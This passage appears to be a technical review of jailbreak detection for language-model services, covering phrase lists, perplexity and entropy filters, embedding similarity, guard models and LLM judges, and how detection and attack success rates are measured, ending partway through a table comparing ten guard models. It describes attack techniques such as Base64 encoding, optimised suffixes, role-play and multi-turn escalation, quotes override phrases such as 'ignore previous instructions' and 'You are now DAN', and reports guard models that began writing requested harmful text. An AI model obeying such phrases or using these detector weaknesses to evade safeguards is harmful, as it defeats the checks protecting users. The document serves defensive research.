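# Detecting Jailbreaks by Combining Lexical, Semantic, Refusal and Multi-Turn Signals

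## What a jailbreak detector sees and how it is judged

A jailbreak is an input or conversation meant to make a language model produce output that its rules forbid. Chatbot companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, but some wordings still get past this training. Developers have therefore added further safeguards, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes as defence in depth. When training fails, a separate check may still catch the request or the reply. Jailbreak detection is the part of this defence that runs while the service is handling a request and can still stop the answer.

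The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's own user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. The terminology is not settled. NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user adds instructions to those of the application's designer, and Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* defines prompt injection as getting around the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as getting around the model's safety mechanisms. The attacker's position is the more useful criterion for detection because it determines where the hostile text enters. A jailbreak detector mainly examines the user's turns, while an injection detector must examine everything the model fetches.

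A plainly harmful request, such as one asking outright for a phishing message, differs from a jailbreak because it disguises nothing. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls the plain request a "seed prompt" and its disguised version an "attack prompt". It also separates the hazard (the kind of harm, such as violent crime) from the attack (the mechanism, such as role-play or an encoding). A detector may miss a well-disguised request if it responds only to hazards, and it will flag people who role-play for fun if it responds only to disguises.

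### The range of techniques

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts attacks into five groups, mostly by how the attacker produces them. People write manual jailbreaks by hand. An automatic search produces optimisation-based jailbreaks, which may end in an unreadable string. A second language model writes and revises generation-based ones. Implicit jailbreaks hide the attacker's intent, for instance in a code or a rarely used language, and multi-turn jailbreaks spread it over a conversation.

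NIST gives two explanations for why hand-written jailbreaks work. In "competing objectives", the attacker sets the model's instruction-following against its safety training. In "mismatched generalisation", the attacker uses a form of input that the model understands but that its safety training did not cover.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) divide jailbreaks more finely by mechanism in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations. The attack succeeded in 185 of them.

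| Family | Mechanism | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | A role or story relaxes the rules | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | A competing instruction overrides refusal | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distractors or complexity bury the request | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Earlier turns corrupt the context | 198 | 17.2% |
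| Encoding and obfuscation | The surface of the text changes | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | The user claims special access | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | A plain request | 110 | 6.4% |

The rows overlap because most conversations combined several techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean the gradual corruption of a conversation, whereas NIST reserves the term for tampering with training data. The success rates come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one class of students, so the ranking may not carry over to larger systems, but the variety of techniques does. Only some of these families leave traces in a prompt's spelling.

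### Three test cases

Three cases are enough to separate most detectors.

In the process question, a user asks how to kill a computer process that has stopped responding. The question is harmless, although it uses the violent verb "kill".

The encoded request is a forbidden request that the user has converted to Base64, a standard scheme that represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Programmers use Base64 every day, so the format alone is not proof of a jailbreak.

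The fraud conversation has five turns. The user asks about the history of email fraud, then why victims believed the messages, then what features well-known examples shared, then for an outline of a typical example, and finally for a scam message ready to send. A researcher or teacher could have asked any of the first three questions, and perhaps the fourth.

### What the service can read, and when

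The request path is the series of steps from a message's arrival to the delivery of the reply. When the encoded request arrives, the service has the prompt, which contains no forbidden words. A detector can measure how odd the string looks, or software can decode it and check the result. If the service blocks the request at this point, it saves the compute needed to run the model.

The service also has the history, meaning the earlier turns of the conversation. The encoded request has no history, but in the fraud conversation the history contains nearly all the evidence of what the user is working toward, and a check that takes one message at a time cannot use that evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish checks that work on single tokens (words or pieces of words), on whole prompts or replies, and on whole sessions.

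Next, the model processes the prompt. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model can decode Base64, its activations should contain some trace of the hidden meaning, even though the surface text shows none. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads these numbers, can then flag the prompt before the model begins its reply. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through another firm's API usually lacks.

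The model then generates its reply token by token, so a monitor can act before the reply is complete. *TERM* (2026), a defence that works during generation, tests how early its monitor raises an alert. Across 21 pairings of model and attack, one version of the monitor flagged an average of 77.29% of attack prompts within 32 generation steps. Its thresholds were set to allow alerts on at most 5% of harmless training examples. The 77.29% is a share of all attack prompts, including any that would not have led to a harmful reply.

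A detector has the best evidence once the reply is complete. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the prompt and conversation that led to it. If the model has answered in plain language, the reply reveals what the encoding concealed. If the classifier blocks the reply, the service replaces it with a stock refusal. Blocking this late wastes the compute used to generate the whole reply, and if the service was streaming the reply, the user has already read it.

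A signal is any measurable quantity on this path that tends to differ between jailbreaks and ordinary use. Lexical signals come from wording and text statistics, such as perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Semantic signals come from meaning, such as a prompt's closeness to known attacks or the output of a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Refusal signals come from the protected model's reaction, either a refusal in its reply or a related pattern in its activations. Multi-turn signals come from the course of the conversation, especially escalation over several turns from harmless requests towards a forbidden one.

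### From a score to a decision

Most signals produce a score, and a detector is a signal with a threshold that turns the score into a decision to flag or pass. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to choose the threshold. The operator scores a set of harmless prompts, decides what share of them can acceptably be flagged, and sets the threshold so that only that share scores above it. With 200 prompts and a limit of 5%, the threshold falls just below the ten highest scores.

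Three rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks, and unlike the other two rates, it depends on how common attacks are.

Attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of attack attempts that obtain forbidden output despite the defence. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, because an attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then complies. If a detector misses 10 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 6 of those 10, the detector's true positive rate is 90% and the system's attack success rate is 4%.

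Over-refusal, the failure to answer harmless requests, is also a property of the whole system, because a request goes unanswered whether a detector blocks it or the model declines it. Researchers test for over-refusal with collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest, OKTest and OR-Bench. Error rates on these collections measure how a system handles hard cases and will usually overstate its error rate on everyday traffic.

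The choice of harmless prompts for setting a detector's threshold matters a great deal. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for several detectors on curated instructions, allowing up to 5% false positives, and then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Its false positive rate on the users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four open models it protected.

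Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but it also lowered the average detection rate on Llama 2 over twelve attack families from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss nearly all attacks at a particular threshold. In the same experiments, MTK reached an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama 3 against attacks that add a machine-found suffix to the request, but it caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% budget. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few high-scoring harmless prompts that determined the threshold.

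### Why rare attacks make precision hard

If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1% finds 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is below 1%. If the operator can lower the false positive rate to 0.05% without losing any detections, false alarms drop to about 500 and precision rises to 16%. Catching every attack at the original false positive rate would add only five detections and leave all 9,999 false alarms.

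If a share b of requests are attacks, and the detector has true positive rate t and false positive rate f, its precision is bt / (bt + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, false positives on harmless requests make up most of the denominator unless f is also tiny. This is why *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of detection as attacks change from month to month, reports true positive rates at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

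The figure of 100 attacks in a million is an assumption, and real services seldom know their own attack rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers the same problem in voice and video impersonation, recommends stating precision over a range of plausible base rates. In its worked example, attacks make up 1% of 100,000 interactions. A defence stops 900 of them but also makes 990 false interventions, so its precision is 47.6%. If attacks were ten times rarer, a defence would need about a tenth of the false positive rate to reach the same precision.

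A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an example from a related task, spotting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. When they made up 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.4%.

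The evidence is mixed on whether a detector can realistically catch 95% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a fine-tuned language model did at least that well after training on the first month of the dataset that also supplied its later tests. Tehabsim and colleagues found no activation- or gradient-based detector that caught more than 41.6% of attacks at the same false positive rate, averaged over twelve attack families. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different detectors, attacks and harmless traffic. The better result is probably due in part to the similarity between training and test data. An operator facing a new technique would not have training data that closely resembles the attacks.

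A precision of 16% is poor if a flag means refusing the user outright, and a veto rule, which blocks a request if any one detector flags it, adds more false alarms with each detector. The same precision may be good enough if a flag only sends the request to a slower, more accurate check, an arrangement known as a cascade.

### Why attack success rates seldom compare

Many papers on defences report a fall in the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why these figures usually can't be compared across papers. The rate normally counts goals rather than individual attacks. A goal is a forbidden request, and it counts as a success if the attacker gets an answer under the study's scoring rule, which varies between studies.

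In one published comparison, one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The lower-scoring attack had one response per request, while the higher-scoring one had 392 (eight samples under each of 49 generation settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising for judgement. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, that probability is 98%.

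Chouldechova and colleagues then sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. Their success rate was 0.83, close to the 0.88 that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak on that model, though the two studies used slightly different judges. The International AI Safety Report found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time within 10 attempts. By the same arithmetic, if the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time.

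An attack's settings also affect its measured success rate. Most attacks have adjustable parts, such as the template or the number of conversation rounds, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that papers tend to report too few combinations. Defenders then can't tell how typical the reported success rate is or which other requests would have succeeded under different settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that changing the settings reversed a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five responses and the rewriting attack to a single line of search, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

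The test requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable, so getting a model to answer such prompts is weak evidence that an attack bypassed its safeguards.

A person or, more often, a program then has to judge the reply. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 replies the researchers examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar problem. Of 40 replies that a widely used automatic judge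 had marked as harmful, only 3 contained harm that a reader could act on.

A judge's error rates can also differ between systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is the judge's true positive rate times α, plus its false positive rate times (1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

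A before-and-after comparison within one study, with the same requests, number of tries and judge, avoids most of these problems. The last one remains because a defence that changes the style of the replies can also change the judge's errors.

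## Signals from wording and text statistics

The simplest lexical detector flags any prompt that contains a phrase from a list of phrases used in earlier attacks. Developers usually write the entries as regular expressions, which are search patterns that tolerate small variations such as extra spaces or an alternative word. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the typical entries "ignore previous instructions", for attempts to override the developer, and "you are now", for attempts to give the model a new role. Many harmless sentences also contain "you are now", so the filter does not block every match. Depending on the confidence level assigned to the match, it rejects the prompt, replaces the matching words with a placeholder, or passes the prompt on with a warning for later checks.

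In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested a larger rule engine with 93 regular expressions, 16 of them for jailbreaks and most of the others for prompt injection and data theft. The engine gives weak evidence less weight when a prompt also contains words such as "debug" or "explain". On 5,000 samples, it flagged 61% of the malicious texts and 6% of the harmless ones, with a median time of 0.63 milliseconds. The developers had no separate test set, so these figures may overstate the engine's accuracy. Even if they held on a service with 100 attacks in a million requests, the engine would find 61 attacks and raise about 60,000 false alarms.

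Rules can also match text they were not meant to catch. A second rule module in the same system flagged 53% of the harmless texts, including all 747 that were in a template for calling a software tool. It flagged only 54 of the 774 harmless texts without the template.

### Normalising and decoding

Two words can look identical but be different strings, for instance if one contains a Cyrillic letter. Normalisation converts text to a standard form before matching. It replaces look-alike letters, removes invisible characters and restores letters that were replaced by digits. Decoding turns encoded text, such as Base64, back into readable text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's engine does both, then tests every pattern against four versions of the prompt, including the original.

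*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI payment agents, reports that its scanner caught look-alike letters, invisible characters and HTML codes without a separate decoding step, but missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding. Because text can carry one encoding inside another, the paper proposes decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result at every level, though it did not test this.

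### Perplexity

A phrase list is little use against machine-optimised suffixes, because the search can produce a new string each time. Those strings do tend to look like gibberish, and perplexity measures this. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

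Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens, each with probability 0.1, followed by a 10-token suffix in which each token has probability 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 20, only twice that of its ordinary part. But the perplexity within a sliding 10-token window reaches 10,000 when the window covers the suffix. Windowed filters can therefore find a short strange passage in a long prompt, but they also give a harmless prompt more chances to cross the threshold.

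Perplexity filtering dates from 2023, soon after the release of GCG, an automatic search that uses a model's gradients to build suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas reported that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, and added a small classifier that used perplexity and length to reduce false alarms. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that whole-prompt and windowed filters both caught every optimised prompt in its test. When the researchers made the search favour probable text as well, its suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed one less reliably. The attack also became less successful at jailbreaking the model, so the filter hindered even an attacker who knew about it.

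Later results for perplexity filters are weaker. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any prompt whose perplexity, measured over the whole prompt, exceeded the highest value among a benchmark's plainly worded harmful requests. It stopped 38% of GCG prompts and none from eight other sets of attacks, which included role-play, Bengali translations and multi-turn conversations. On the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, it had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 guardrail versions they compared.

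Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same division for hostile instructions in emails. Perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

### Token-anomaly statistics

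Text statistics that need less compute and no language model can pick up some of the same oddities. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) computes eight for each prompt: its length in characters and in words, the average word length, the shares of punctuation, capitals, digits and non-alphanumeric characters, and a measure of how often words repeat.

Entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters. It equals −Σ q(c) log₂ q(c), where q(c) is the share of the string made up of character c. A long string that uses all 64 Base64 symbols equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's system looks for long Base64-like sequences with an entropy above 4.5 bits per character. The length matters because a string of 22 characters cannot reach 4.5 bits even if all its characters differ.

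Developers can also train a model to recognise nonsense. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used one such model, a "gibberish scanner" from the LLM-Guard toolkit, to look for trigger phrases inserted into prompts.

### Classifiers over word counts

A classifier can learn from labelled examples which words matter, so a developer does not have to choose them by hand. TF-IDF, a common way to prepare the text, gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the prompt and less if it is frequent across the whole collection. It also works on pairs of words or short runs of characters.

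Majhi and colleagues trained such classifiers on data from nine public sources. When the test prompts came from the same sources, a linear classifier caught 95.5% of the attacks, and 97.4% of its flags were correct. It took 3.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, at an estimated $0.17 per million requests. A fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small language model, did only slightly better and cost $13.54 per million. When the researchers corrupted the test prompts with misspellings, digit substitutions and invisible characters, the best word-count classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 0.968 to 0.948, while Gemma's fell from 0.974 to 0.687.

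The classifiers did much worse on new sources. After training on four sources, the best word-count classifier caught only 27% of the attacks from the other five. One of the classifiers gave 72% of those attacks a confident "harmless" score, so a cascade that rechecks only uncertain cases would have let them through. Part of the drop is probably because the task changed. The classifiers had learned the vocabulary of the many disguised requests in the training sources, whereas the unseen sources, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of plain harmful requests.

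*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tests detection of novel jailbreaks more cleanly, by leaving one type of jailbreak out of training and testing on that type alone. Word counts can also mislead when applied to replies, where they mostly capture an instructional style, according to *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026).

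### Linguistic features in clinical training

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of how a user writes instead of word counts. The data were 158 conversations, containing 2,302 prompts, from 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students practise on simulated patients. Two annotators labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or not, and six rated it for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction.

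The researchers fine-tuned small language models to predict the average ratings from the text. The best model for each feature explained between 50% and 61% of the variation. Seven standard classifiers then used the four predicted ratings to decide whether a prompt was a jailbreak. The final test used 281 prompts from 11 conversations kept out of training. For cross-validation, the researchers repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the remaining data and tested on the other fifth.

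| Classifier | Test precision | Test true positive rate | Test F1 | Cross-validation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74.6% | 82.0% | 0.781 | 0.908 |
| Naive Bayes | 72.9% | 83.6% | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Logistic regression | 70.3% | 85.2% | 0.770 | 0.912 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 72.5% | 82.0% | 0.769 | 0.911 |
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 83.6% | 0.761 | 0.907 |
| LightGBM | 69.0% | 80.3% | 0.742 | 0.909 |
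| Decision tree | 57.9% | 72.1% | 0.642 | 0.875 |

The random forest's scores correspond to catching 50 of 61 jailbreaks and flagging 17 of 220 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 7.7%. Much of the fall in F1 from cross-validation to the test comes from the mix of prompts. The cross-validation scores imply that about half of those prompts were jailbreaks, compared with 22% in the test, and the lower share alone reduces precision. The true positive rate also fell, from about 90% to 82%. Using human ratings instead of predicted ones raised the best test F1 to 0.871.

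A larger problem is that the study defines a jailbreak partly as a decline in professionalism, relevance, ethical behaviour or contextual alignment. The four features measure nearly the same things, which makes the high scores less surprising. The scores are also weak evidence about jailbreaks that seek forbidden information, because much of what the annotators labelled was students being silly or going off task.

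The error analysis covers prompts that at least four of the seven classifiers got wrong. The classifiers missed a question about whether a patient's family included any clowns, probably because the rest of the sentence was a normal clinical question. They also missed an instruction to listen to a patient's forehead, which is medically absurd but politely phrased, and polite requests for the answer to the exercise. The false alarms included unfinished sentences, theatrical role-play and friendly remarks such as "Good for you." Some of the labels were doubtful. For example, annotators had marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak, although a doctor might well ask it.

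### Fluent attacks and alarming words

Polite requests for the answer got past the clinical classifiers because their wording was ordinary. Fluent jailbreaks get past perplexity filters for the same reason. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a filter with a 10-token window on 100 jailbreaks, most of them from public sources. Across five thresholds and six models, the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. The result is clear, although the sample is smaller than 3,000 because the records repeat the same 100 prompts.

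The reverse failure is blocking harmless text because it contains alarming words. In one configuration of Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's system, a check meant for replies mistakenly ran on the first 100 characters of each prompt. It searched for words such as "password" and "secret", along with other patterns. The check blocked 27 prompts, 23 of them harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

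A phrase list that included "kill" would also wrongly flag the first section's question about killing a frozen process. A narrower rule could exempt "kill" near "process", but someone has to anticipate each exception. A perplexity filter should pass the question because it is ordinary English. A word-count classifier may also pass it if its training data included enough technical questions.

A phrase list applied only to the raw text misses the encoded request. The request has high entropy and probably high perplexity, but so does an image or data file that a programmer has encoded in Base64. Decoding separates these cases better, since the filter can then flag any listed phrase in the decoded text. If the hidden request uses unlisted wording, it is still as hard to detect as a fluent paraphrase.

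In the fraud conversation, every message is fluent and none is encoded. A rule for the word "fraud" would flag the opening question about its history, even when a teacher asks it. A rule for "write a scam message" might catch the last turn if the user used those words. Majhi and colleagues found that one word-count classifier flagged 96% of 500 escalating conversations by the second turn. But those conversations followed a template, and the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag harmless conversations on the same subjects.

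### Are lexical checks obsolete?

Lexical checks are usually justified on the grounds that they remove known attacks with little computation, although attackers can easily reword a known jailbreak and guard models can read text that a phrase list cannot interpret. People copy jailbreak templates from one another and keep much of the wording, which is why the linear classifier caught 95.5% of attacks from familiar sources at about an eightieth of the language model's cost. Perplexity can also take almost no extra computation because, as the Gemini report notes, a well-designed service can reuse probabilities the model already computes.

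Lexical checks are also easy to audit. A rule gives the same result each time, and a developer can find the pattern responsible for a bad decision and change it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced 24 of the 27 blocks to specific words. Classifiers that use word counts are a little less transparent, but if the classifier is linear, a developer can still inspect the weight of each word.

There is less evidence that such checks improve a whole system. Majhi and colleagues put a regular-expression filter in front of their best word-count classifier. The filter decided 18% of the cases by itself, so the classifier could not correct the filter's mistakes. The average time fell from 49 to 32 milliseconds, but F1 also fell, from 0.968 to 0.909.

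A model may also refuse known attacks without a filter. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defence in place, while the other two answered 24 and 56. For the first four, a filter could have saved computing time but could not have prevented any harmful replies. On Llama 3, Wang and colleagues' perplexity filter reduced the success rate of GCG from 13% to 10%, but the average success rate over nine attacks was almost the same with the filter (23.9%) as without it (23.7%).

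Lexical checks are therefore most useful when the model is weak or compute per request is limited, and it is safer to use a match to trigger a second check than to treat it as a final verdict. The amount of work they save depends on the share of real attacks that reuse known wording, which none of these experiments measured.

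## Signals from meaning

Semantic detectors respond to what a text means, so they can recognise a known jailbreak after a user has reworded it. Some compare a message with stored examples. Others are guard models trained on labelled prompts. A service can also give its rules to a general-purpose language model and have it check messages against them.

### Similarity to stored examples

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together, so "disregard what you were told earlier" should land near "ignore previous instructions", although the two have no word in common. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors u and v,

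cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe an open-source program that sits in front of several language models and chooses which one should answer each request. It also screens requests for jailbreaks. The operator supplies a list of jailbreak examples, such as "You are now DAN" (a persona that supposedly has no rules), and a list of harmless ones, such as "Help me write an email". The program computes the vectors of all the examples when it starts. When a message m arrives, it computes one more vector and then a contrastive score,

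δ(m) = max cos(m, j) − max cos(m, b),

where j runs over the jailbreak examples and b over the harmless ones. By default, the program flags a message that scores 0.10 or more.

Suppose the question about killing a frozen process has a similarity of 0.45 to the nearest jailbreak example but only 0.30 to the nearest harmless one, because the harmless list has nothing about computers. Its score is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, so the program flags it. If the operator adds a programming question to the harmless list that has a similarity of 0.60 to the user's question, the score drops to −0.15 and the program lets the user's question through. The harmless list therefore matters as much as the jailbreak list, and it should resemble the service's real traffic.

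Each new jailbreak example can raise a message's score but never lower it, so a threshold of 0.10 may flag more messages, including harmless ones, as the jailbreak list grows. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction makes the threshold robust across embedding models. It cancels any constant that a model adds to all its similarities, but if a model squeezes its similarities into a narrow range, the differences shrink too and fewer attacks will reach 0.10. It would be safer to recalibrate the threshold on real harmless prompts after changing the list or the model.

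The router can pair this score with a classifier based on BERT, a family of small language models that read a whole text at once. The classifier labels the message as benign, injection or jailbreak and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The paper suggests a threshold of 0.4 for a strict rule on financial questions, 0.65 for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool, where false alarms would be a bigger problem than missed attacks. In a typical configuration, the classifier checks the latest message at 0.65, the contrastive method takes the highest score over all the user's turns, and the program blocks the request if either detects an attack. An operator can also block only at a confidence of 0.9 or higher and attach a warning to requests between 0.4 and 0.9.

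Embedding similarity is fast, taking a median of 15 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. But Liu and colleagues report no detection rate or false positive rate for either jailbreak method, so it is unclear how many attacks the pair would catch or how many false alarms the either-or rule would add.

### Guard models

Most guard models are fine-tuned language models with a few billion parameters. They normally receive a policy along with the text to classify. The guard in Qi, Wu and colleagues' *DARWIN* (2026) receives a list of nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal data, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and jailbreaks. It writes "Safe" or "Unsafe" on the first line and any categories that apply on the second. A service that allows political discussion would need a different policy, and probably different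 training labels.

An operator can adjust a guard's threshold if the guard's output is a score. For Google's ShieldGemma, software computes the score by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. If a guard prints only a label, the operator can't adjust the threshold without access to the probabilities behind it.

Some guards generate an argument before the label. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guard trained to do this. It generates up to 24 tokens in favour of the most plausible harmless reading of the prompt, up to 24 in favour of the most plausible harmful reading, and up to 40 comparing the two. It then identifies the winning reading and gives a label, and for unsafe prompts it also lists the words that support the verdict. The base model generated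 the training arguments itself, so the method needs no larger teacher model.

Generating these arguments slows detection. ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt on one GPU, compared with 0.07 seconds for a guard without reasoning. The arguments are also an imperfect record of how the model reached its decision. When two people checked 200 examples, the written comparison agreed with the final label in only about 85% of them.

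With ordinary fine-tuning, the arguments lowered the F1 score on all three datasets when training and test prompts came from the same source. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over every output token, so the one-word label has little effect on the total when the argument is long. Islam and colleagues instead averaged the error within each part of the output and then added the averages. With that change, ARBITER beat the guard without reasoning on all three datasets, by 0.9 to 3.2 points.

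Guard models can correct both main failures of lexical checks. A version of ARBITER trained on the WildGuardMix dataset caught 96.2% of the jailbreaks and flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a separate collection. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts use alarming words innocently, it flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts and caught 97.0% of the harmful ones. The process question is similar to XSTest's harmless prompts, so a good guard should usually let it through.

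A guard that detects openly harmful requests can still miss disguised ones. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but only 31.2% of the prompts in JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier that detects attack patterns, may have the opposite weakness and miss harmful requests that aren't disguised. Islam and colleagues list an F1 of 8.5% for its larger version on AEGIS2.0, a general dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. The router's contrastive score probably has this weakness too if the operator stores only examples of attacks, because a plain request for a phishing message need not resemble a jailbreak such as "You are now DAN".

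### A general model as judge

A general-purpose model can do the same job without special training. The service sends it a prompt that contains the rules, the text to assess and a format for the answer. The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt.

Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way, but to score attacks after an experiment rather than block them on the request path. They prompted GPT-4o with OpenAI's usage rules, the attacker's harmful goal and the reply, and asked it to summarise the user's intent, compare the reply with that intent, check both for prohibited content, and give a score from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Rescoring the same outputs with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed each attack success rate by at most about two percentage points.

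That agreement is weak evidence that a judge would work as a live detector. Two judges can produce similar averages while disagreeing on individual cases. More importantly, the prompt given to both models stated the attacker's goal, whereas a live detector would have to infer it from the disguised message alone.

A judge may also follow the text it is supposed to assess. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of cases and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When asked for a sample fake news article, one of them began to write it. Young suspects this happens because the models were first trained as chat assistants. If so, a general model used as a judge could fail in the same way.

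Young calls this more dangerous than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text, but in most services the user never sees the guard's output. The more practical problem is that the software is built to read a label, and the guard returns prose instead. Treating an unreadable verdict as safe gives attackers a way through, while treating it as unsafe increases false alarms.

### Ten guards on new prompts

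Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points.

These accuracy figures depend on the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that passes almost everything will score much higher on the public set even if it is equally poor at detecting harmful prompts in both. The published figures are enough to calculate the detection rate for harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

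| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | Harmless classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
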